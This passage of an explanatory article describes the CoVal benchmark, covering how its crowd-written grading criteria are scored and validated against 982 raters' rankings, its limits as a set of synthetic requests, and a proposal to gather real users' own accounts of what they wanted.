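Participants didn't see each other's criteria, so only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average of +5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10 points, the same as a new criterion that its writer rates +10. The formula therefore lets one person's strong opinion count as much as the moderate opinions of 16 people, and someone else might reasonably weight them differently. For each request, the shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict.

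To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. The criteria seem to capture the group's preferences but predict any one person's poorly.

CoVal shows that non-experts also add requirements the user didn't ask for. One request is for the "economic advantages of polygyny in rural senegal". Some participants wanted the answer to keep to those advantages, while others wanted Islamic context or a discussion of gender equality. CoVal-core requires the answer to mention gender equality, which may be worth including, though the user asked only about economic advantages.

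CoVal's requests are synthetic, so its participants were judging how a model should answer someone else, not a request of their own. Their judgments are useful for deciding how models should handle contested topics, but less useful for finding out whether a particular person got what they needed. And since the topics are mostly matters of values, CoVal can't show whether a crowd would write a safe rubric for a question about medication.

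None of these benchmarks combines real requests with the users' own accounts of what they wanted. A chatbot company could collect both by asking some consenting users to write down, after a conversation, what they had hoped for and what they could have done without. A professional would then add only the points that the user couldn't have known to ask for. In the earlier example, the baker would state the 300-word limit and the lawyer would add the point about the roof.
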